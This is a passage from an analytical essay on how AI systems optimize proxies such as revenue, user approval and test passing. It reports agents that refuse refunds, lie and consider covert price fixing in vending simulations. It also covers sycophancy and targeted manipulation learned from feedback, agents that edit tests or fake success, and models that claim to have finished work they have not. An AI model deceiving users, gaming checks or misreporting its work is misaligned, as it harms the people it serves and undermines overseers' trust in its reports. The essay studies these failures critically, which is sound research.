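Opus 5 earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but less when they competed in the Arena. The same was true of the earlier pair: Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 alone and GPT-5.5 averaged $7,524, but GPT-5.5 won in the Arena. So the claim that GPT-5.5 paid its refunds and earned more is true only of the Arena.

Competition changes which skills matter. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, as Andon Labs notes, so an agent gains a lot from undercutting its rivals. An agent working alone has no rivals to undercut and gains more from buying cheaply. Andon Labs finds that the best solo performers use their tools steadily throughout the year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers.

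Refunds are too small to decide the outcome. If the $655 that GPT-5.6 Sol paid in refunds covers the same six runs as the figure for Opus 5, it comes to about $109 per run, or 1.5% of the final balance. Opus 5 would still have come second if it had paid as much. Opus 4.8 spent more than eighty times GPT-5.6 Sol's average yearly refunds on a fake membership.

The samples are small too, with only five or six runs behind each solo average, and the ranges on the leaderboard are wide. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7's earlier record by $245, but Andon Labs gives Opus 5's average as $11,182 plus or minus $2,094. Even the best agents earn far less than the simulation allows. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the developers' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. An agent could therefore gain far more from better planning than from withholding refunds.

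Measuring how much an agent earns from bad conduct would require a controlled comparison, such as running the same model many times with and without a rule against lying to suppliers, and doing the same for refunds. Comparing Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 can't isolate the effect of honesty, because the models also differ in pricing, planning and other behavior.

### Whether the simulated customers hold grudges

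A customer who never gets her refund should be less likely to buy from the same machine again, but nothing in the published description of Vending-Bench 2 indicates that this happens. According to Andon Labs, sales depend on "factors such as day of the week, season, weather, and price". This list may be incomplete, but it doesn't mention complaints, refunds or reviews.

The earlier version of the test supports the same conclusion. In their 2025 paper on the original Vending-Bench, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson describe a demand model in which each product has a usual price and customers buy less when the agent charges more. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. It does not account for how the agent treated earlier customers. The second version may account for this, but its published list of changes mentions only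 that unhappy customers may demand refunds.

If refusing a refund has no effect on later sales, the 0.5 in the refund calculation becomes 0. Paying the refund then loses $3.50 in week 1 or week 50, and no horizon is long enough to make it worthwhile. The one-year deadline would still matter for stock and equipment, but it couldn't explain why agents refuse refunds.

Vending-Bench shows that some agents will sacrifice something outside the stated objective, such as fair treatment or honesty, for very small gains in the score. It therefore tests what agents do with an omitted attribute, much like the gym case, where the agent sacrificed a stranger's place in the queue. Because customers keep coming under these conditions, the benchmark can't show that an agent drives them away by maximizing revenue.

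It is also unclear why GPT-5.5 paid refunds. They cost money and probably brought nothing back, so an agent that cared only about its balance and knew how the simulation worked wouldn't have paid them. GPT-5.5 may have followed a standard of fair dealing that it learned in training. Or it may have assumed that angry customers would stop buying, as they would in a real business, and paid to keep them. In that case it was trying to maximize its balance and misjudged the simulation.

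A simulation in which customers buy less after being refused a refund, and the agents are told this, could distinguish these explanations. An agent maximizing only its final balance would pay refunds early in the year and refuse them in the last few weeks. An agent that refused them all year would be planning badly or ignoring the customers' reaction. If an agent still paid refunds in the final week, when no future sales were at stake, something other than the balance would have to explain those refunds.

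### An invitation to be ruthless

The instruction to do "whatever it takes" creates another difficulty. An owner who says this to a human manager doesn't usually mean that fraud is acceptable, and a sensible manager knows this. But the words do encourage an agent to put the balance first, and Andon Labs deliberately made the scoring rule clear so that agents would know exactly what to optimize. The stated and intended objectives are arguably the same here, because the purpose of the exercise is to see who ends up with the most money.

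If so, the agents' lies aren't semantic misalignment, though they may be wrong for other reasons. The case for calling them that is stronger if we treat the simulation as a rehearsal for running a real company, as its developers do. The developers expect AI models to manage entire businesses soon, and a business owner would usually want to stay within the law and keep her suppliers.

Some agents also suspect or know that the business isn't real. Andon Labs quotes Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment to a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Refused refunds in a test are therefore weaker evidence that the same model would refuse them in a real shop, where it might treat customers differently.

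The comparison with games is imperfect, though, because players of a bluffing game have all agreed to be deceived, and nothing in the agents' published instructions indicates that lying is part of this game. Many people would feel uncomfortable cheating simulated customers even if they knew nobody would suffer. An agent that relies on its own judgment that a situation is fake can also be wrong, and would then harm real customers.

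Fable 5 still rejected some misconduct in the simulation. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. Early in one run it called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, whatever its severity. Price fixing through vague messages is harder to detect than a false insurance claim.

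The risk of getting caught also seems to explain some of Opus 4.8's better behavior. In its reasoning, it rejected one cartel as "risky and probably against the rules", and in another case it considered whether anyone would report it. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instead written that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Written reasoning isn't a perfectly reliable guide to why a model acts, but the difference would matter in a shop, because an agent that behaves well only to avoid a penalty has no reason to pay a refund once it learns that refusing carries no penalty.

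Agents in the Arena learn that lesson quickly. They can report misconduct to management, but every report gets the same automatic reply, and management never intervenes. TechRepublic compares this to a company that gives an agent a hard sales target and a complaints process that changes nothing.

### When buyers can punish a seller

Real buyers can go elsewhere and warn others, which gives a seller a selfish reason to be honest. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues measured how much a good record is worth. A well-established dealer sold matched batches of old postcards on eBay, some under his usual name and some under new names with little history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for those sold under the established name.

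That premium measures goodwill in dollars. On sales of $10,000, a dealer who ruined his name and started again under another would lose roughly $800. A seller who stood to make $2,000 by shipping inferior goods would still come out ahead. Marketplaces can change this calculation with heavier penalties, but a good reputation alone protects customers only when the seller would lose more from ruining it than he gains by cheating.

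In a second experiment, the researchers compared new sellers with and without negative ratings and found that one or two bad ratings made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. An agent that tested its market by cheating a few customers could reasonably conclude that cheating carried no penalty, even if a longer record of complaints would eventually hurt it.

Reputation works even less well when buyers can't tell how good a service was. A driver whose car runs again after an expensive repair usually doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have worked. Economists call such services *credence goods*, because the buyer has to take the expert's word for what she needs. The seller can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he never did.

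*The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter, reports a laboratory experiment on these markets with 936 participants. Some played customers with a minor or a major problem, and others played sellers who alone knew which it was. The researchers varied the rules and found that making sellers liable for fixing the problem improved the market greatly. Neither letting customers check which treatment they had received nor letting sellers build a reputation helped much, if at all. Competition reduced prices and increased the number of sales, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

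These results suggest that a revenue target is most dangerous for agents that give expert advice. If a customer never learns that she bought an unnecessary repair, she will come back. Return visits are usually a good sign, but here the company can't use them to judge whether she got what she needed. Measuring revenue over a longer period doesn't help either, because the company loses no future business by overcharging her.

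Alexander Erlei put language models into the same kind of market in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). Markets with AI experts were generally less efficient than all-human markets, but the AI experts earned considerably more than human experts, at their customers' expense. The sellers dealt with each customer only once, so they had no future business to lose, and the size of the effect may differ where customers return. A company that compared AI and human experts by earnings alone would still choose the AI. A company could also create the problem by training a model to increase sales, since the model can learn to make misleading pitches without being told to mislead.

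### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, automated much of its customer service, and its managers later said they had given too much weight to one measure. In February 2024, Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under two minutes on average, compared with 11 minutes before. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

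Besides looking at costs, the company reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. If those figures were right, the assistant was quick and cheap and didn't appear to annoy people.

In May 2025, however, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that "cost unfortunately seems to have been a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna had organized the work, and that the result was lower quality. He said it was important for the brand that customers always be able to reach a person if they wanted one. Klarna began recruiting people to answer customers remotely, on flexible schedules that he compared to Uber's, and hoped to attract students and people in rural areas.

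His statement is unusually direct evidence that a company optimized a proxy and disliked the result, but it doesn't show how much goodwill Klarna lost. The company published no figures showing that customers left or bought less because of the assistant, and a chief executive has other reasons to promise better service in public, especially when his company is preparing to sell shares. The satisfaction scores from the first month are also hard to reconcile with his later judgment. Quality may have fallen as the assistant took on harder cases, or the average score may have hidden a minority of customers with complicated problems who badly needed a person.

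Klarna kept the assistant for routine questions and continued to expand its use while hiring people to handle the rest. Many headlines wrongly described this change as Klarna giving up on AI. By late 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved the company $60 million.

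## Approval against the person's interest

Klarna measured whether customers liked its assistant. Chatbot developers go further and train their models on people's approval. This works well when people approve of answers that serve them, but optimizing a model heavily for approval can also produce answers that please people while misinforming them or leaving them worse off. The best-known result is *sycophancy*, telling people what they like to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

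### How a rating becomes a training signal

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers optimize a chatbot for the score of a reward model, which has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. If $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is usually

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

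Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her business plan, and it can give a flattering answer or a candid one. If 60% of raters prefer flattery, the formula scores the flattering answer $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, higher than the candid one. Ideal training would multiply each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. If the original model gave each answer half the time and $\beta=0.1$, flattery becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely as candor. The chatbot then flatters about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred the candid answer. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a mild majority preference into nearly uniform behavior.

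Companies can also use ratings from their own users, such as a thumbs-up below an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that these ratings are free, while paid raters are expensive, and that satisfied users are good for business. But users reveal things about themselves as they talk to the model, which paid raters normally don't, so the model can learn what pleases a particular kind of user.

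The earlier overoptimization experiments couldn't show whether a person's approval matches what she needs. That depends on whether she can check the answer, whether she enjoys hearing that she is right, and whether any harms appear before or after she rates it.

### When the rater can't check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the first of these with human evaluators. They trained small models (7 billion parameters) on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for that problem, which averaged 34.

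For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of this same task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests, and rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the set.

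The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer-science students to judge answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
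| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the answers were barely more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

When defending wrong answers, the trained models invented more plausible statistics than the original models did and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer small, separate functions. Evaluators resorted to writing their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them.

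The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the reward was at fault, not the training method.

The evaluators had three minutes per question, and the passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which few people can read in that time. The short limit helps explain why they made so many errors even before training, but not why errors increased afterward, since the limit stayed the same. The Chatbot Arena result is the most relevant to commercial practice, because companies use such data to train and advertise their models. But the experiment used small models and can't show how often today's assistants mislead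 the people who rate them.

### Moloch's Bargain

Customers reading an advertisement can't check much of it either. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports that models trained to win over customers, voters and social media users became less honest as they became more persuasive. The title alludes to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value.

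El and Zou had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The researchers instructed both models to stay faithful to the source. For each source text, the model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all 20 characters from short biographies. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

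The researchers trained on these choices in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* keeps the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, discards the other, and trains the model to produce more like the winner. *Text feedback* does the same but also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. If $a$ is the source text, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the messages, $m_y$ is the winner and $t_i$ is the opinion of audience member $i$, training makes these quantities as small as possible on average:

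$$L_{\text{rejection}}=-\log\pi(m_y\mid a)$$

$$L_{\text{text}}=L_{\text{rejection}}-\sum_{i=1}^{20}\log\pi(t_i\mid a,m_1,m_2).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. Neither formula contains a term for accuracy. The prompt still included an instruction to stay faithful, but training rewarded following it only when the audience preferred faithful messages.

To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new source texts per task. They call each check a probe. The table gives the percentage of messages each probe flagged, averaged over three runs.

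| Probe | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
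| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most rates rose, but the abstract makes the rise sound larger than it was. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is Llama's relative rise under text feedback, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more flagged pitches per 1,024. In two of the three runs, the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. The whole increase comes from the third run, where the probe flagged unusually few of the untrained model's pitches.

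The abstract also pairs results from different training methods. The 6.3% sales gain came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9%. These sales gains are percentage points above an even split, so the trained model won about 56% of simulated choices against its untrained version. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with the harms from Qwen, which gained 2.4 points in that condition.

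Misrepresentation therefore can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if the three extra flagged pitches had turned certain losses into certain wins, they would have added only 0.3 points to a gain of 5.9. The model must have become more persuasive mainly in ways this probe doesn't detect. Some of those could still be misleading. The probe tests whether a text recommends or excuses unfair and deceptive business conduct, but doesn't directly test whether the pitch matches the product. One pitch for a watch case praised its "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone.

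The social media results are more striking, but they differ by model. Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled under text feedback, from about 17 posts to 49, with similar results in all three runs. Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though its posts also became more popular. "Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. That includes errors that are hardly propaganda, such as a post that gave a death toll of 80 when the article gave at least 78.

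El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Training again made the models more persuasive. Misrepresentation and populism also rose on average, and Llama's misrepresentation under text feedback went from 2.44% to 3.58%, a clearer rise than the one reported in the abstract. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Training for approval doesn't always make a model less honest, and the effect depends on the model and on what the audience likes.

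The researchers also checked whether people would agree with the simulated customers. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one from Llama before training and one from after text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, though each person made about 25 of them, so it somewhat overstates the certainty. The result supports the claim that the trained model's descriptions are more persuasive to people. But the researchers didn't test whether false statements were responsible, and nobody bought a product or could find out whether it matched its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences can look things up and punish fabrication, which might make honesty more profitable than it was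 here.

### When the rater is the user

Williams and colleagues studied what happens when a model learns from the people it advises. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations as those users would. Training then moved the model towards the highly rated conversations and away from the poorly rated ones.

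In therapy-like conversations, some users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to give it. It learned to agree with users who asked about politics, however extreme their views. In a travel-booking task, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip. A user who is told that her flight is booked will probably give a thumbs-up before learning at the airport that it isn't.

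The most worrying result came from a version of the therapy task in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from details in their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. This won the most approval, because sensible advice pleased the other 98%. The behavior is also easy to miss, since someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with these users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

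The researchers tried two fixes, and neither worked well. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behavior fell little, but the model scored better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. Second, they had another AI remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then steered more users away from booking, which the filter often missed.

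The experiment used simulated users because, the researchers explain, deploying such models to collect real ratings would have been expensive and ethically doubtful. The vulnerable users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to target than they might be in real life. The result still held when the model didn't get such explicit clues. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single people out, but not how many people would actually reward harmful advice. A few months later, OpenAI got some evidence about its own users' ratings.

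### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model received with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

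OpenAI said in a short statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025), a software blogger, called this explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI then gave a more detailed one on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

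A small change in the mixture can be enough to reverse a model's behavior. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal but 3 points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, flattery's overall advantage is

$$3w-(1-w)=4w-1.$$

The candid answer wins as long as $w$ is below 0.25. It leads by 0.2 points at $w = 0.2$ and trails by 0.2 points at $w = 0.3$. These numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that does no visible harm at one weight can determine which answer wins at a slightly higher one.

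OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favorable results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

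The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. These are forms of approval, which the new training had increased. A more sycophantic model should do better on such a test, much as Bing's broken search engine did better on queries and revenue.

OpenAI's account doesn't quite support the common, simple story that thumbs-up data made ChatGPT sycophantic. The company wrote that users' ratings had "likely" amplified the change, and it reported no experiment that removed this signal and kept the others. Its first statement had also described such ratings as an ordinary part of training, which is hard to reconcile with the second unless earlier models had used them in some other way. OpenAI was also explaining its own mistake, and it published no data that would let outsiders check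 the explanation. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the disclosure but considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, according to *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*.

### What flattery does to people

OpenAI withdrew the update because the flattery had become obvious. A milder version could stay in use longer, and users may like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, measured how often chatbots take a user's side, then tested how this affects people.

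The researchers gave 11 models three kinds of text: 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models still endorsed the writer's behavior in 51% of these posts, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

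The main result, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and no relative increase from zero is possible. On the requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. On this reading, the models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%.

The zero is also partly due to how the researchers chose the posts. Individual Reddit users sometimes side with an author whom the majority condemns, and a model that disagreed with the majority at random would also endorse some of these authors. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the baseline, but a test that didn't need a verdict on who was right would be more convincing. *When the market asks no price* describes such a test from a 2026 benchmark called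 ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides of a moral conflict in 48% of cases. A model that tells both sides they are right is flattering at least one of them, regardless of which side Reddit users would favor.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the rest got one that didn't.

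In the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the others did. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their behavior, or about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 43% and 62% for feeling right and 21% and 28% for willingness to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those given disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those given flattery.

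People nevertheless rated the flattering advice 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted its source more, and were about 13% more likely to say they would go back to it. Some called the advice "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much.

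These results complicate the earlier case for counting return visits, which assumed that people stay away from a service that wastes their time. Participants planned to return for advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and they had no way of noticing the damage. A company that switched from counting thumbs-up ratings to return visits would therefore still reward flattery.

The experiments' limits make the harm harder to judge. Participants reported what they intended to do right after a single conversation, and no one checked whether they later apologized. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. There was also no neutral group, because people tended to read "neutral" replies as agreement. Part of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people feel guilty, rather than from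 flattery making them feel innocent, and good advice arguably should make someone who has behaved badly feel guilty.

The rates that Cheng and colleagues measured may no longer hold for the assistants people use in late 2026. The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models of about the same age, which developers have since replaced. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat serious behavior problems as grounds for delaying a launch. The findings about people should last longer, since they depend on what a reply says rather than which model wrote it.

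### What approval gets right

The main counterargument is that training on approval also produced much of what makes these assistants useful. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Raters prefer an answer, so the model learns to give one. They also prefer answers that are clear, polite and roughly the right length, and nobody has a formula for those qualities that could replace human judgment.

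The size of this contribution is hard to establish. Bengio and colleagues note that AI improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, but these techniques include much more than training on approval.

Ratings do contain real information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators initially rejected about 70% of the wrong programs they saw. A signal that good can improve a model considerably before the model learns to exploit the signal's weaknesses. Some flattery may come from training that pushes helpfulness too far. *Helpful, harmless, honest* describes sycophancy as possibly "an artefact of helpfulness taken to the extreme", since assuming the user is right is an easy way to seem helpful.

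Developers can avoid relying on approval when they have a better measure. Wen and colleagues got more accurate models by rewarding correct answers, but only because each question had a known answer and each program had thorough tests. There is no known answer to whether a man should apologize to his brother. In its first statement about GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help if the man's opinion of the advice changed once he saw how the quarrel turned out, but the rating would still come from only one of the brothers.

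## Whether understanding the intention is enough

A natural objection is that semantic misalignment is a fault of simpler systems and should fade as models get better at working out what people mean. A system that ranks articles by clicks has no information about what readers want from an article, whereas a modern language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people explain what they want, what annoys them and what they take for granted.

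### The house of cards

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave a talk in October 2024 called *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. In it, she describes a robot that someone sends to clean up a room containing a beautifully built house of cards. Around 2015, she feared that the robot wouldn't know to leave the cards standing. She no longer does, because Google's Gemini, when asked about this situation, responds that the person probably cares about the house of cards.

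She now worries that a model can predict what people want without acting on it. Developers train a model towards a separate target, such as the score of a reward model built from human ratings, rather than training it to do whatever it predicts people would want. A robot rewarded for clear surfaces scores higher if it sweeps the cards away, even if it can accurately predict the owner's reaction.

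One could skip the ratings and ask the model what people want. Dragan finds this promising but thinks models' answers are still too unstable. In her example, someone asked a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if making their lives better was too hard. The model said no when asked for a yes or no with an explanation, because the happiness would be fake, but it said yes when asked for only a yes or no. An objective built from such answers would depend on how someone phrased the question.

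Her argument can be set out in four premises:

1. The model can predict what people would approve of in the situation at hand.
2. Its training or instructions reward something that sometimes differs from this.
3. When the two differ, the model does what earns the reward.
4. It can do so competently in situations that it never met in training.

If all four hold, a better understanding of people won't close the gap. Researchers can test the first by asking models what a user wanted, and the cases of clicks, revenue and approval already support the second. To test whether models follow the reward over their own knowledge, researchers need a task that models can pass by defeating its purpose, and some evidence that the models knew the purpose. They can test competence by measuring how consistently models behave over long tasks. Dragan's further claim, that nobody can yet turn a model's knowledge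 into its training target, is harder to test. A method that worked would refute it, but failed attempts can't prove that no method exists.

She also argues that understanding the intention can make the failure worse. A model that misunderstood its users would act openly, so they could correct it, but one that knows they would object has a reason to hide what it is doing so that they don't stop it.

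### Agents that know and go on

METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model that had gamed its task said, when asked, that the user didn't want this. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that every model it checked for cheating on cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least once. But when asked, these models acknowledged less than half the time that cheating wasn't allowed.

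An answer given afterwards is limited evidence of what the model considered while it worked. The model may be judging its actions for the first time, because the question hints at a problem.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked at what agents wrote during the task. They gave seven models 20 small programming jobs, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed, which no honest solution could achieve. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the test file or wrote code that satisfied the faulty test.

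Agents cheated in 467 of 840 attempts. In 97% of those, two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognized in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification, and in 34% they agreed that it had called its own approach a hack or cheating. Only 30% of the reports to the user explained the conflict clearly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose no shortcuts in 200 hypothetical dilemmas that the researchers gave it beforehand, but cheated on 86% of the coding attempts.

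Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238. Nearly all the cheating agents had also noticed the conflict, so noticing it can't be what separated the honest models from the rest. This is good evidence that understanding isn't enough, but it also shows that some models act on what they understand without a reminder.

Recognizing a conflict isn't quite the same as knowing what the user wants, though. The instructions supported either choice, and one agent concluded that the tests were "the source of truth". A human contractor might also satisfy a strange test and mention it in the handover note. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did roughly this. It cheated in 69% of its attempts but explained the conflict clearly in 84% of those. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated every time and never explained the conflict clearly. Dragan's prediction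 about hiding therefore fits only one of these two models. The better evidence that agents acted against a known intention is that they described their own work as a hack in a third of cases.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports similar behavior in ordinary use. On long, difficult tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. When asked whether they had completed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not. The essay calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking", and the proxy in this case is appearing to have finished the job. It suggests that training rewarded the pattern on tasks where graders couldn't easily check the work.

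The author doesn't think these models have a coherent wrong goal, and attributes most of the behavior to a jumble of habits that did well in training. The essay is based on one person's experience of pushing models to their limits, and the author can't always tell bad aims from lack of ability. The author sees a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year, but expects it to persist on work that even experts have trouble judging. Anthropic has released several newer models since the essay was written.

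Other agents have acted against standards that they could state or that were in their instructions. One vending agent called price fixing illegal and later considered it anyway. Some models wrote misleading pitches after being told to stay faithful to the source.

If the training target matters more than the model's knowledge, further training on a target should increase gaming even when the model already understands people. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before and one from after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason through problems. The eight test settings included a sales job with a quota and a customer-service job in which the agent could avoid bad ratings by inviting only friendly customers to rate it. Gaming rose in every pair, by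 32% to 170%. Both models in a pair presumably knew much the same about people, so the comparison supports Dragan. But the training also made the models more capable, and some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them.

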